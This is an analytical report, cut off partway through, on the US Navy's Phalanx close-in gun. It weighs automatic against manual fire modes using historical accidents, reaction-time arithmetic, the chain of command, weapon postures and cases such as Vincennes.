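The gun can hurt people much farther away than it can reliably hit a missile. NavWeaps lists a range of 6,000 yards (5.5 km) for rounds fired with the barrel raised to 45 degrees, more than three times the maximum effective range it gives for the gun. Rounds fired at a low target come down sooner, but those from Jarrett reached a ship at least two miles away.

Most rounds in a burst will probably miss, because the gun fires a great many of them at a small target. The naval version fires solid metal rounds, which remain dangerous until they hit something or fall into the sea. The US Army's land version, which defends bases against mortar shells, fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the risk to civilians and friendly troops, according to NavWeaps.

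A friendly ship is therefore in danger if it is beyond the target, roughly in the line of fire, and within about three nautical miles of the gun. Warships escorting one another often sail that close. Missouri and Jarrett did, and Iwo Jima was evidently close enough to El Paso for El Paso's rounds to kill someone aboard.

Manual mode protects nearby ships from stray rounds less than it protects friendly aircraft from being targeted. If a real missile is coming, the operator is right to fire, and the rounds that miss travel as far as they would in automatic mode. The pause before firing helps only if someone has already worked out which ships lie behind the target. Even then, the crew may have to choose between accepting a missile hit and risking some damage to a nearby ship.

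### Maintenance and practice

Every known death from a Phalanx accident happened in an exercise. Target practice requires a loaded gun and an object flying toward the ship, often with other ships nearby, so it carries many of the dangers of combat.

The first of these deaths came on 10 February 1983, when the frigate USS Antrim shot down a drone at close range off the East Coast of the United States. Wreckage bounced off the sea and hit the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. The gun had hit the right target, but dangerously close to the ship, so manual mode would not have prevented the accident if the operator had fired at the same moment.

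Maintenance accidents have even less to do with the choice of mode. On 5 May 1994, sailors on the cruiser USS Lake Erie were testing the gun's firing circuit at their berth in Pearl Harbor when the gun fired two live rounds. Navy investigators concluded that the crew had not properly carried out the required inspections and had missed the rounds in the ammunition drive. The Navy believes the rounds landed in undeveloped mountains, and nobody reported any damage. No radar contact triggered the firing, so keeping the gun out of automatic would not have prevented it, but making sure the gun was empty would have.

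### Do the accidents count against automatic mode?

These accidents are weak evidence against putting the gun in automatic. The table shows the gun's mode and the crew's role in each case, as far as either is public.

| Accident | Harm | Mode | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Antrim, 1983 | One civilian killed, ship damaged | Not public | Fired at a drone in an exercise |
| USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989 | One officer killed, one sailor injured | Not public | Fired at a drone in an exercise |
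| USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991 | Superficial damage to Missouri | Automatic | Put the gun in automatic; no known order to fire |
| USS Lake Erie, 1994 | None reported | Maintenance test | Tested the firing circuit with live rounds still in the gun |
| Yūgiri and the A-6, 1996 | Aircraft lost, two men slightly injured | Not stated | Ordered fire too early |

The Jarrett incident is the only case in which an official source records that the gun was in automatic. The mode did fail, since the gun fired at a harmless target with a friendly ship behind it. But Iraqi forces were firing missiles at these ships that day, and most captains would want the gun in automatic under those conditions. The damage to Missouri was superficial, and much less than two missiles had done to Stark.

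Japan's inquiry into the Yūgiri case later blamed the two officers, but the case is easy to misread because the first reports suggested that the gun was at fault. In The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), Japanese officials said that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft, and that something had gone wrong.

Newspaper reports of the inquiry do not give the gun's mode. "Fire" may have meant pressing the button in manual mode, or releasing the gun to select the aircraft by itself. In both cases a person decided when the gun could shoot, and decided too soon. Yūgiri's gunnery officer knew that a friendly aircraft was there, and the gun had no way to identify it as friendly, but human control still did not protect the aircraft.

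Brindel was cautious in 1987 because of how the gun works. The three accidents that harmed another ship or a friendly aircraft all happened later, and the way the gun works is still a better argument for caution than they are.

The US Army took a similar view of its Patriot missile, which defends areas on land. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing that year recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and described its ability to identify aircraft as unreliable. The comparison is limited because Patriot can reach aircraft many kilometres away, so a mistake in automatic endangers far more of them than a mistake by a close-in gun.

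The single known accident in automatic doesn't prove that the mode is safe either. If crews usually take the gun out of automatic when friends are near, as Brindel's did, the mode has had few chances to go wrong. A fair comparison would need to count how often friendly aircraft flew within range of a gun in each mode, and how often the gun fired or started to engage them. No navy appears to have published such a count.

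Near misses would be the most useful evidence, especially cases in which an automatic gun began to track a friendly aircraft and an operator stopped it. They are also the least likely to become public, because there was no damage to explain.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities* omits both the Antrim and Iwo Jima deaths. The command does not claim the list is complete, but the list includes other accidents that killed one person, as well as a steam accident on Iwo Jima in 1990, a year after the shooting. If the Navy's own historians can miss a death, there may well be other mistaken shots that harmed nobody and that the public has never heard of.

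## How many seconds does a crew lose by waiting to switch?

A crew that leaves its close-in gun in standby until a missile appears probably loses about 20 seconds, mostly while people decide what to do. If the missile is subsonic and the ship's radar picks it up at the horizon, the crew usually still has time to use the gun. If the missile is supersonic or is noticed late, the ship may have less than 20 seconds to respond.

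The estimate is a rough sum of two figures, because no navy appears to have published how long crews take to change the gun's mode. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) puts a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. The three engineers worked on an American system that coordinates a ship's short-range defenses. The other five seconds are the time a gun with power would need to fire, according to the Navy spokesman who spoke to Thompson.

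### When the ship can first see the missile

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is quite close. The distance at which it comes into view is roughly:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

The first square root gives the distance from the antenna to its horizon, and the second gives how far beyond the horizon the radar can still detect a missile at that height. The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radio waves slightly downward and extends the radar horizon by about 15 percent.

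A radar antenna 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 3 metres from about 23 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 77 seconds. One travelling at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, takes 33 seconds. Both subsonic and supersonic missiles exist, according to *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a Navy training text.

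A taller mast gives only a modest gain because the distance to the radar horizon depends on the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height to 30 metres adds less than 7 km, or 22 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one.

Crews will often get less time than the formula suggests. A rotating radar may take several seconds per sweep, and it usually has to detect a contact more than once to confirm it is real. Prengaman and colleagues used a shorter horizon of about 10 nautical miles (19 km), which allows for the way radar energy travels over the sea. Their example missile flies half a nautical mile (926 metres) every second, so it arrives in 20 seconds. If the crew took 15 seconds to decide, five would remain and the missile would be within 5 km. They concluded that a defense against such a missile has to be automatic.

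### How long the gun has

The gun itself works at much shorter distances. According to NavWeaps, it ranks threats at 10,000 yards and opens fire at 4,000 yards. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second is about 30 seconds from impact at the first distance and 12 seconds at the second. At 700 metres per second, those times fall to 13 and 5 seconds. Both distances are for the 1988 version, Block 1, so they may not apply to the older gun on Stark or today's Block 1B.

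A gun that opens fire a little after the 4,000-yard point may still stop the missile. A round leaving the barrel at 1,113 metres per second needs at least 1.3 seconds to reach the gun's maximum effective range of 1.5 km. On these numbers, the gun could start about six seconds late against the slower missile, or about two seconds late against the faster one, and still have rounds meeting it at that range. The true margins are probably smaller, since rounds slow down in flight and a late start removes any chance of a lucky early hit.

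The table uses the same distances for four speeds. The slowest is an assumed speed for a small propeller-driven drone, and the fastest is that of the missile in Prengaman and colleagues' example.

| Target speed | Horizon (23 km) to impact | 10,000 yards to impact | 4,000 yards to impact | How late the gun can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 462 s | 183 s | 73 s | 42 s |
| 300 m/s | 77 s | 30 s | 12 s | 6 s |
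| 700 m/s | 33 s | 13 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| 926 m/s | 25 s | 10 s | 4 s | 1 s |

The gun itself adds short delays in both manual and automatic modes. Early versions took up to half a second to reach their full rate of fire, and the original mount needed almost a second to swing through 90 degrees.

Firing late also makes a successful hit more dangerous to the ship. Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that debris from a missile destroyed at very short range could strike the ship, as drone wreckage struck USS Antrim in 1983.

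### From standby to manual

A gun that is off needs five minutes or more to get ready, and a missile at 300 metres per second flies 90 km in five minutes. A crew therefore can't start the gun in time to meet a sea-skimming missile that has already come over the horizon. The spokesman said a gun with power needs five seconds, but it is unclear whether that includes finding and tracking the target, so the real delay from standby may be somewhat longer.

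Before anyone touches the panel, somebody has to notice the contact and report it. The tactical action officer then has to judge it and give an order, which another officer may have to relay to the operator. Fifteen seconds seems reasonable for a practiced watch, but Prengaman and colleagues did not say how they arrived at that figure or how it divides among these steps.

A similar, more recent figure is for the time a captain has to decide, which may be less than the time a captain would take. In a CBS interview in February 2024, quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain in the Red Sea had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a missile. Rev's transcript of the interview, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, shows that he was talking about ballistic missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

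The attack on Stark provides some actual timings, though from a watch that was not expecting to fight:

- The second radio warning to the Iraqi pilot came 37 seconds after the first, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).
- The crew locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft about five seconds before the first hit, roughly two minutes after the tactical action officer noticed that it had turned toward the ship.

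A sailor took 45 seconds to arm the decoy launchers. In that time, a missile at 300 metres per second flies 13.5 km and one at 700 metres per second flies 31.5 km, so the faster missile could come over the horizon and hit the ship before the sailor had finished. The crew can ready the gun without going outside, but someone has to be at its panel.

Even so, Stark's crew had enough time to ready a gun that was in standby. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the first launch at 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) from the ship, and Fandom's *USS Stark (FFG-31)*, a wiki article, puts the second at 15.5 nautical miles (29 km). At 300 metres per second, the first missile would have flown for about 139 seconds and the second for about 96.

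The two distances look about right. The missiles hit 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the second had seven nautical miles less to fly, so the pilot must have fired them a little over a minute apart. To cover seven nautical miles in that time, he would have been flying at roughly 350 to 400 knots (650 to 740 km/h), which is plausible for a jet.

If the crew had begun a 20-second switch when the lookout reported a light on the horizon, the gun could have been ready about a minute and a half before the first missile came within 4,000 yards. The first missile was still more than a minute away when the aircraft launched the second.

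### From manual to automatic

A gun in manual is already searching and tracking, so switching it to automatic probably takes very little time. The delay comes from people deciding to switch and passing the order, and the best available estimate of that delay is again 15 seconds.

Once the gun is tracking a single missile and recommending fire, switching to automatic saves almost no time, because the tactical action officer can order the operator to fire in the time it takes to order a change of mode. Automatic saves time mainly when more missiles are on their way, or when the crew selected it before the missile appeared. Ousborne argued for this kind of preparation, in which operators set rules beforehand instead of trying to react to each threat as it arrives.

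Automatic fire can also involve some waiting. The system that Prengaman and colleagues described requires stronger evidence that a contact is real to fire the gun automatically than to recommend firing. Its designers would accept one false recommendation every so many hours (the number is classified), but would accept false automatic engagements by the gun only a tenth as often.

Collecting the extra evidence takes time, so an alert operator acting on a recommendation might lag the machine by less than the 15-second figure implies. Officers can choose a more sensitive setting, which makes the system fire sooner but make more mistakes. This all applies to a system that combines several of the ship's sensors, and a gun working alone may behave differently.

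### The operator's delay in manual

In manual mode, the gun is already following the target when it recommends firing, so the ship loses only the time the operator takes to respond.

No published measurement of that time seems to exist. An operator who is watching the panel and already has permission to fire might need two seconds. By the figures above, that delay leaves time to spare against a missile at 300 metres per second, uses up the whole margin at 700, and is too long at 926.

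An operator who has to ask permission is in a much worse position. If the operator asks only when the gun recommends fire, at about 4,000 yards, an answer that takes 15 seconds comes too late even for the slower missile, which hits in 12. Asking when the gun first ranks the contact would gain 18 seconds against the slower missile, which is enough. The faster missile would be only 13 seconds from the ship at that point, so the answer would still come too late.

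The next table adds up the delays, assuming 15 seconds to decide and pass an order, 5 seconds for a gun in standby to become ready, and 2 seconds for an operator to press fire.

| Starting point | Delay | Missile's travel at 300 m/s | Missile's travel at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby, crew switches to automatic | 20 s | 6.0 km | 14.0 km |
| Standby, crew switches to manual and fires | 22 s | 6.6 km | 15.4 km |
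| Manual, operator must ask permission | 17 s | 5.1 km | 11.9 km |
| Manual, operator may fire at once | 2 s | 0.6 km | 1.4 km |

A crew whose gun is in standby saves only about two seconds by switching it to automatic rather than manual. Keeping the gun in manual beforehand, with an operator who is allowed to fire, saves about 18 seconds compared with switching it from standby to automatic.

### When people are fast enough

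Automatic mode adds little against a single slow drone that somebody has already seen, because the crew has plenty of time. At 50 metres per second, the drone comes only 1.1 km closer during a 22-second delay, and the gun could start firing 40 seconds late. The crew can use that time to look at the target through Block 1B's camera. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation by the gun's manufacturer, lists a separate mode for slow aircraft and small boats.

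A crew has enough time to respond to a subsonic missile if the warning comes early. A missile detected at the horizon takes about 65 seconds to reach the 4,000-yard point, three times as long as the crew needs to bring the gun out of standby. If nobody notices the missile until 10,000 yards, the crew has 18 seconds, and the gun would be ready about two seconds late. That might still be good enough, but only if nobody had to repeat a report or look for the operator.

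A supersonic missile travelling at 700 metres per second takes about 28 seconds to get from the horizon to the 4,000-yard point. A crew that detected it at the horizon and reacted immediately could switch from standby to automatic with only about eight seconds to spare. A few slow radar sweeps, or one question about what the contact is, would use up those seconds. If the crew first notices the missile at 10,000 yards, it will hit before they have finished switching. In that case the gun has to be in automatic already, or in manual with an operator who may fire without asking permission.

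Several missiles at once make manual mode harder still. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were promoting missiles that could arrive almost together. A single gun must engage them one at a time, and in manual the operator may have to respond separately to each. Two responses of two seconds each would use four of the 12 seconds available against missiles flying at 300 metres per second, and four of the five available at 700. Ammunition is less of a constraint, because a full Block 1 magazine lasts about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

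The attack on Stark was easier to defend against than this. The second missile was 6 to 9 km behind the first, so an operator could have dealt with them separately.

A crew could therefore reserve automatic fire for targets too fast for people to handle. In sample instructions from Prengaman and colleagues, the gun fires automatically only at contacts moving at 500 knots (930 km/h) or more. A missile at that speed is about 14 seconds from the ship when it reaches the 4,000-yard point, so the crew handles only slower targets, which give it more than 14 seconds. But some friendly jets can also fly faster than 500 knots.

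## Who may order automatic mode, and when?

On an American warship, the captain decides when to switch the close-in gun to automatic, and can authorize the tactical action officer to decide instead. No public rule specifies when captains must use automatic mode. Most of the evidence from the decade after the attack on Stark suggests that the Navy did not respond to it by making automatic mode compulsory in combat zones, contrary to a popular account.

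### From the captain to the gun panel

The captain has both the authority and the duty to defend the ship. *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of US Navy Regulations, requires captains to take "all necessary and appropriate action" in self-defense. Captains may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for how they use it. Captains may also depart from their orders, on their own responsibility, if they immediately report the departure to whoever gave the orders.

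The standing rules of engagement require commanders at every level of the American forces to make sure their people know when and how to use force in self-defense, according to Integrated Publishing's *Master At Arms*, an online copy of a Navy training manual. Superiors can add measures for a particular operation. Parts of the standing rules and many of the additions are classified.

Those additions can cover a single weapon. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for American military lawyers, notes that rules of engagement may grant or withhold authority to use particular weapons systems or tactics. A fleet commander could therefore forbid automatic mode near a busy air route, or require it off a hostile coast. Without such an order, the captain decides whether to use automatic mode.

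In the 1990s the Navy encouraged captains to make such choices without asking first. The Surface Officer Warfare School taught a course called "Fighting the Ship" to officers about to take command, and many of the slides are public. One slide, *Fighting Doctrine*, quotes the Navy's baseline instruction to take the initiative and "inform superiors of the results". According to the instructor's notes, the Navy had previously put more emphasis on keeping superiors informed along the way.

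A captain delegates authority through battle orders, the written instructions on how to fight the ship. *Battle Orders* says these must include the choice of equipment modes and should settle how much latitude the tactical action officer has in releasing weapons. A second slide with the same title adds that they should leave no doubt about the captain's intentions. One captain might let the tactical action officer switch the gun to automatic whenever a missile seems likely. Another might require a call to the captain's cabin first, which would use up most of the time available to fire the gun.

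These instructions may go into effect without approval from anyone outside the ship. According to course notes from the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School (SWOS), a captain's superior may review the battle orders but does not always do so. A training group checks that the ship has them and that the crew fights by them. The ship's own officers and watch teams are expected to review them most thoroughly. Two ships sailing together can therefore have different rules for the same type of gun.

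The operator at the panel turns the switch, but the public documents do not settle whether operators may do so on their own initiative. After the attack on Stark, the Navy Office of the Judge Advocate General released a finding that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior technician set the gun to manual. This hints that officers were not the only ones who could change the setting, since investigators would otherwise have had little reason to name the technician. The finding is only about manual, though, and a captain might well let a technician choose that setting but not automatic.

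Other navies have a similar officer, called the principal warfare officer in the British and Australian navies and the operations room officer in the Canadian navy. How much authority these officers have over a close-in gun depends on each captain's orders and on national rules that governments mostly keep secret.

Japan's official inquiry into the destroyer Yūgiri is a better comparison, because it examined how officers had used their authority over a Phalanx. It blamed the captain as well as the gunnery officer, so in Japan, much as under US Navy Regulations, a captain who let a subordinate give the order was still responsible for it.

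### Permission to switch and permission to fire

In manual mode, a captain can authorize one person to bring the gun out of standby, so that it searches and tracks, and only another to order it to fire. The crew can then get ready early without anyone having decided to shoot.

A gun in automatic mode needs no further order to fire, so whoever may select that mode may also, in effect, authorize fire at anything that meets the gun's criteria. That authority covers targets nobody has seen yet, and it lasts until someone changes the mode back. Battle orders would therefore contradict themselves if they let an officer select automatic but reserved every decision to fire for the captain.

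Separate permissions are not always safer, as an accident aboard the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga showed in October 1992. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how Saratoga's officers began a simulated missile attack on "enemy" ships during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. They woke the missile crew shortly before midnight without telling them the attack was a drill.

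An operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The ship's weapons coordinator passed the request to the tactical action officer, who agreed. Neither officer understood that the missile crew used those words only when preparing to fire for real. One of the crew asked whether this was "the real thing", and the operator in the combat center said yes without checking with either officer.

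About ten minutes later, the tactical action officer gave another order, which the operator relayed to the launcher. The crew fired two missiles, which hit the Turkish warship Muavenet 17 seconds after launch. Five people were killed, including the ship's captain, and 13 more were seriously injured.

People gave permission at every stage, but each assumed the others understood the situation the same way. The missile crew could speak only to the one operator and could not tell which ships they were aiming at. Saratoga's captain took no direct part in the firing sequence. The Navy's court of inquiry thought he should have, so that he could stop a mistaken order.

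The Saratoga case involved a longer-range missile in an exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often a close-in gun would go wrong. But it suggests that more steps between the officer and the trigger don't always protect friends. Saratoga's crew had about ten minutes in which a single question to the right officer would have stopped the launch. With an automatic gun, that kind of discussion has to happen before anyone switches the gun to automatic.

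The court recommended giving the tactical action officer and weapons coordinator a means of "command by negation" over self-defense weapons. In the Navy, this means a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. This arrangement suits an automatic gun better than a chain of permissions does, but only if the superior is watching and can object before the gun fires.

The court also recommended that Saratoga normally keep people on watch at its close-in guns in Condition III. It did not say which mode the guns should be in.

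### Weapon postures

The Saratoga accident prompted the Navy to write guidance, at first called "fire breaks", on preventing accidental weapon firings. According to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, the fleet still had more than 15 major accidents or incidents involving weapons after the guidance took effect. By 1994 the Navy had three numbered postures, in which a higher number means the weapons are further from firing.

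| Posture | Firing devices | Time to make ready | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Removed and in the captain's custody, with ammunition locked away | Possibly several hours | Home port and local American waters |
| 2 | Held by people the captain has authorized, but not installed | Possibly several minutes | Routine deployment |
| 1 | Installed | A few actions by the watch | Exercise firings, or when an operational commander orders it |

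The firing devices are mechanical or electrical parts that a weapon needs in order to fire. *Weapon Posture 3* and *Weapon Posture 2* describe the crew removing them so that a mistaken button press or a faulty circuit cannot fire the weapon. Removing them would have helped on USS Lake Erie, where sailors testing a circuit in port fired two live rounds.

These precautions take time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 36 km in two minutes, and a ship's radar may first detect it at 23 km, so a crew that needs even two minutes to install a part will not have the gun ready. The estimate of 20 seconds to bring a gun out of standby (15 for the crew to decide and 5 for the gun to get ready) therefore holds only if all its firing devices are already in place.

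The Navy may have treated the close-in gun differently from other weapons. The notes to the slide on posture 3 refer students to a page on the gun in the Navy's 1994 guidance, but the slides do not reproduce it. That page may have set out which modes each posture allowed, so it is probably the most useful missing document on this question.

Posture 1 is the hardest to interpret. *Weapon Posture 1* states that a ship's fire control systems may be set to track and engage automatically "at command discretion". According to the notes, however, the crew cannot fire any weapon from posture 3, 2 or 1, and must first move the system into "a more tactical mode".

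These two statements are compatible if a weapon has more than one safeguard. The crew might let the computer choose a target and prepare to engage it, but leave another switch set to prevent firing until someone moves it. On this reading, posture 1 brings a ship close to automatic fire but does not permit it. The slides do not name the switch or explain how this works on a Phalanx.

"At command discretion" probably means that the captain, or someone acting with the captain's authority, may choose the automatic setting but does not have to.

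The school taught captains to add a fourth setting, called "tactical", for heightened danger. In *Ship Systems Configuration*, it comes after posture 1 and is the setting in which weapons can fire. A captain who wanted the gun in automatic and free to shoot would presumably have needed it. The Navy's guidance had only the three postures, so each captain had to write down what "tactical" meant on that ship.

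Postures do not take away the right of self-defense, but *Weapon Postures &amp; ROE* says they "may impede ability to defend own ship". The notes make the captain responsible for moving to a higher state of readiness when the ship needs protection. The captain must also tell the immediate superior about any departure from the assigned posture, but does not have to wait for a reply.

A group commander can also set one posture for every ship in the group. The course notes hosted by FAS call this the first widely accepted method for putting a whole group into a known state of weapons readiness. A shared posture should reduce surprises between neighboring ships, such as when Jarrett's automatic gun fired toward Missouri. According to the same notes, the restrictions are mainly for peacetime, and ships are expected to leave the postures when the alert level rises.

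### Hold, tight and free

Weapons control orders are a separate set of instructions about which aircraft a crew may shoot at. American and NATO forces use three:

- Under weapons hold, crews fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. Navies often say "safe" instead of "hold".
- Under weapons tight, they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, they fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

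The commander responsible for air defense normally gives these orders, and may give different ones for different areas. Before the accident, Saratoga's real situation was "white and safe", meaning nobody expected an air attack and crews could fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

None of the three corresponds exactly to a mode on the gun. Weapons tight requires someone to identify the target as hostile, but the basic Phalanx classifies contacts only by how they move. A crew that leaves the gun in automatic under weapons tight is assuming that anything flying toward the ship at missile speed is hostile. That assumption is reasonable far from friendly aircraft but poor beside an aircraft carrier.

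Even weapons free does not make automatic mode a simple choice, because crews must still spare aircraft they know to be friendly.

Even weapons hold does not clearly rule out automatic mode, because it allows self-defense, which is the gun's only purpose. A captain who expected a sea-skimming missile could argue that automatic fire was self-defense prepared in advance. A superior who wanted to prevent this would do better to name the gun and the mode in the order than to rely on the word "hold".

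### Deciding before the missile appears

A pre-planned response is a set of actions that the crew carries out as soon as it receives a particular warning. *Battle Orders* recommends such responses for ships that may have to move quickly from a peaceful setting into combat. In a simple version, when the crew hears "missile inbound", the gun operator might select automatic, another sailor might launch chaff, and the bridge might turn the ship to give the gun a clear view.

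A pre-planned response gives the operator authority to change the mode in one defined situation only. It also saves time. If a crew normally needs 15 seconds to judge a contact and pass an order, a missile at 700 metres per second travels 10.5 km in that time. With the response already planned, the operator only has to hear the warning and act, which removes most of the 15 seconds and leaves mainly the 5 seconds the gun needs to come out of standby.

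The response depends on the warning reaching someone who can act on it. On Stark, the lookout's call of "missile inbound" never reached the tactical action officer. The officer would not have needed to hear it if the gun operator had been at his panel with orders to act on those words from anyone.

A false warning can set off the same actions, so the choice of trigger matters. A lookout's shout is fast but may be wrong. Requiring a second sensor to confirm it makes a mistake less likely but uses up some of the seconds the response was meant to save.

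*Fighting Notebook* suggests that captains prepare for this by keeping their battle orders together with a summary of the rules of engagement, threat timelines and a checklist for reconfiguring the combat systems. Crews also need practice. According to the Naval Safety Command, American strike groups now take a course before they deploy to refine and exercise their pre-planned responses, but it comes at a hectic time and ships can struggle to send everyone who should attend.

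### What moves a ship up or down

*Ship Systems Configuration* starts from the local threat and current intelligence, then takes account of the ship's capabilities and limits. A report that an enemy has moved missile launchers to the coast is a good reason to raise readiness. A faulty gun may be a reason to change how the crew uses it, or to rely more on other weapons. Stark's gun had been failing one of its tests, which was relevant to that decision.

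Some captains tie their weapon settings to the warning color, so that Warning Yellow or Red brings a fixed set of changes. This is easy to remember, but the color indicates only the danger from the enemy, not whether a friendly helicopter is about to land. It also fails if people disagree about the color, as Stark's captain and watch did. The school preferred "tactical postures" because a captain can set them separately from the color.

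Friendly flights pull in the other direction, as they did for Captain Brindel. Nearby ships matter too, because stray rounds can reach them.

The hardest cases combine a real threat with many friends nearby. *Own Ship Considerations*, a slide about evacuating civilians from a foreign country, lists anti-ship missiles, aircraft, shore batteries and patrol craft for captains to consider. It follows the list with the question "CIWS in remote manual?", meaning the close-in gun in manual mode, controlled from the combat information center. Evacuations often rely on helicopters, which would explain why the slide suggests manual even within reach of enemy missiles. This is only a suggestion, and a captain could decide against it.

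A ship's location often decides whether to use automatic mode. In home port, where people and aircraft are close by and attack is unlikely, the firing devices are kept out of the gun. In the open sea during a war, with no friends within several kilometres, a captain has much less reason to avoid automatic mode.

Whoever changes the setting also has to tell the captain, since a captain who is wrong about the setting may make bad decisions about other matters. When a missile hit the Israeli warship INS Hanit in 2006, its captain reportedly did not know that some of the ship's defenses had been switched off.

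### Did the Navy require automatic mode after Stark?

Cole, in *The Phalanx CIWS Fires 75 Rounds Per Second*, writes that the Navy changed its doctrine after the attack on Stark to require that the gun be in automatic mode in combat zones, but he cites no source. The claim needs better support, because such an order would have removed the captain's choice where it matters most.

The Navy's investigation records that new rules of engagement for the Gulf followed the attack. The released copy does not describe the changes, and the Navy blacked out most of the recommendations. The missing material could include a temporary order about the gun, but the only public finding about what the watch failed to do with the gun refers to manual mode. The 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the tactical action officer should have selected automatic when the aircraft turned toward the ship, but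 this was an opinion, not a Navy rule.

Later practice does not fit a general requirement. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the crew of the battleship Missouri reportedly kept the ship's four close-in guns in standby off Kuwait and switched them to automatic only when an attack came. The ship was firing at enemy forces, so it was plainly in a combat zone. Its captain may have ignored a requirement, but more likely none existed.

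The Navy's teaching later in the decade also allowed for choice. *Battle Group Operations* lists posture 1 for air-warfare weapons in the Fifth Fleet, which covers the Gulf. In that posture, the crew had to take another step before any weapon could fire, and automatic engagement was at the command's discretion. This evidence is a little weaker than Missouri's case because the Gulf was mostly at peace by then and the close-in gun may have had its own rule.

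So the claim is probably false as a general statement about Navy doctrine. But a local commander may have ordered automatic mode at some point, and current orders for ships under missile attack are classified. One lesson from Stark was that crews should be readier to use automatic mode, and Cole may have turned that into a formal rule.

### The 2026 Fighting Instructions

In 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, issued new Fighting Instructions that deal with delegated authority more directly. Knowles, in *US Navy Fighting Instructions Emphasize EMSO*, quotes their plan for an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework", which is meant to define who may make which decisions, how that changes during a campaign, and what units may do when they lose contact with their superiors. It covers units from a single AI-enabled drone to a carrier strike group.

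This probably changes little for the close-in gun. The framework is mainly a response to enemies who jam or destroy communications, and a captain has never needed a radio link to switch the gun to automatic. The passages Knowles quotes don't mention the gun or its modes.

Captains could still apply the instructions' principle of matching delegated autonomy to "demonstrated situational competency" when they write their battle orders. This means giving more freedom to those who have shown they can handle the situation. For example, a captain could let a tactical action officer select automatic only after the officer has done well in drills with both missiles and friendly aircraft. The principle is harder to apply to the gun itself, because tests can show that it hits targets but not that it can distinguish friendly aircraft.

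## What happened when other crews faced the same choice?

Stark's crew prepared too little and did not fire. Of four later crews that faced a similar choice, one made much the same mistake, two shot at aircraft that were no threat, and one destroyed a real missile in time. No machine is known to have chosen a wrong target by itself in any of these cases. The three later cases that went badly did so largely because people were wrong about what was flying, or might be flying, near the ship.

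| Ship | What the crew believed | State of the defenses | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter was attacking | Missiles ready; one close-in gun in automatic with "hold fire" on, the other broken | Captain, with a superior's agreement | 290 people dead on an airliner |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | The enemy had no anti-ship missiles | At least some missile defenses off or in standby | Disputed | Four sailors dead |
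| USS Gravely, 2024 | Missile attacks were likely | Close-in gun ready, mode unclear | Unclear | Missile destroyed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Missiles were coming and friendly aircraft had landed | Missiles ready, IFF faulty | Captain | One American jet lost, crew alive |

### How the rules changed after Stark

After the attack on Stark, the United States changed its rules of engagement for the Gulf twice before Vincennes shot down the airliner. The public version of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) omits the text of the rules, but Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior officer, described the first change in his review of the inquiry. He wrote that the new rules clarified what captains could do when an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. Captains did not have to wait to be fired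 on, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people".

Stark's captain could already fire to stop an imminent attack, so "clarified" is probably the right word for the new rules, which seem to have changed the emphasis more than the authority. In September 1987 the United States also warned other countries' pilots that its ships were taking extra precautions, and that an aircraft could be in danger if it did not identify itself when asked or if it flew in a threatening way.

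The second change came after American and Iranian forces fought for a day in April 1988. President Reagan then allowed American ships to fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command. Until then, American crews could only maneuver aggressively to deter such attacks, unless their own ship was in danger.

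In the month before the shootdown in the summer of 1988, American crews in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The challenges themselves could be dangerous. On 8 June, the crew of USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and the pilot turned as they directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

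### USS Vincennes, July 1988

Vincennes was a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to computers and long-range missiles. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz. Captain Will Rogers took the ship toward the boats and, with permission from his superiors, opened fire. The crew were still fighting the gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft.

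The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes behind its timetable and flew almost straight toward the ship.

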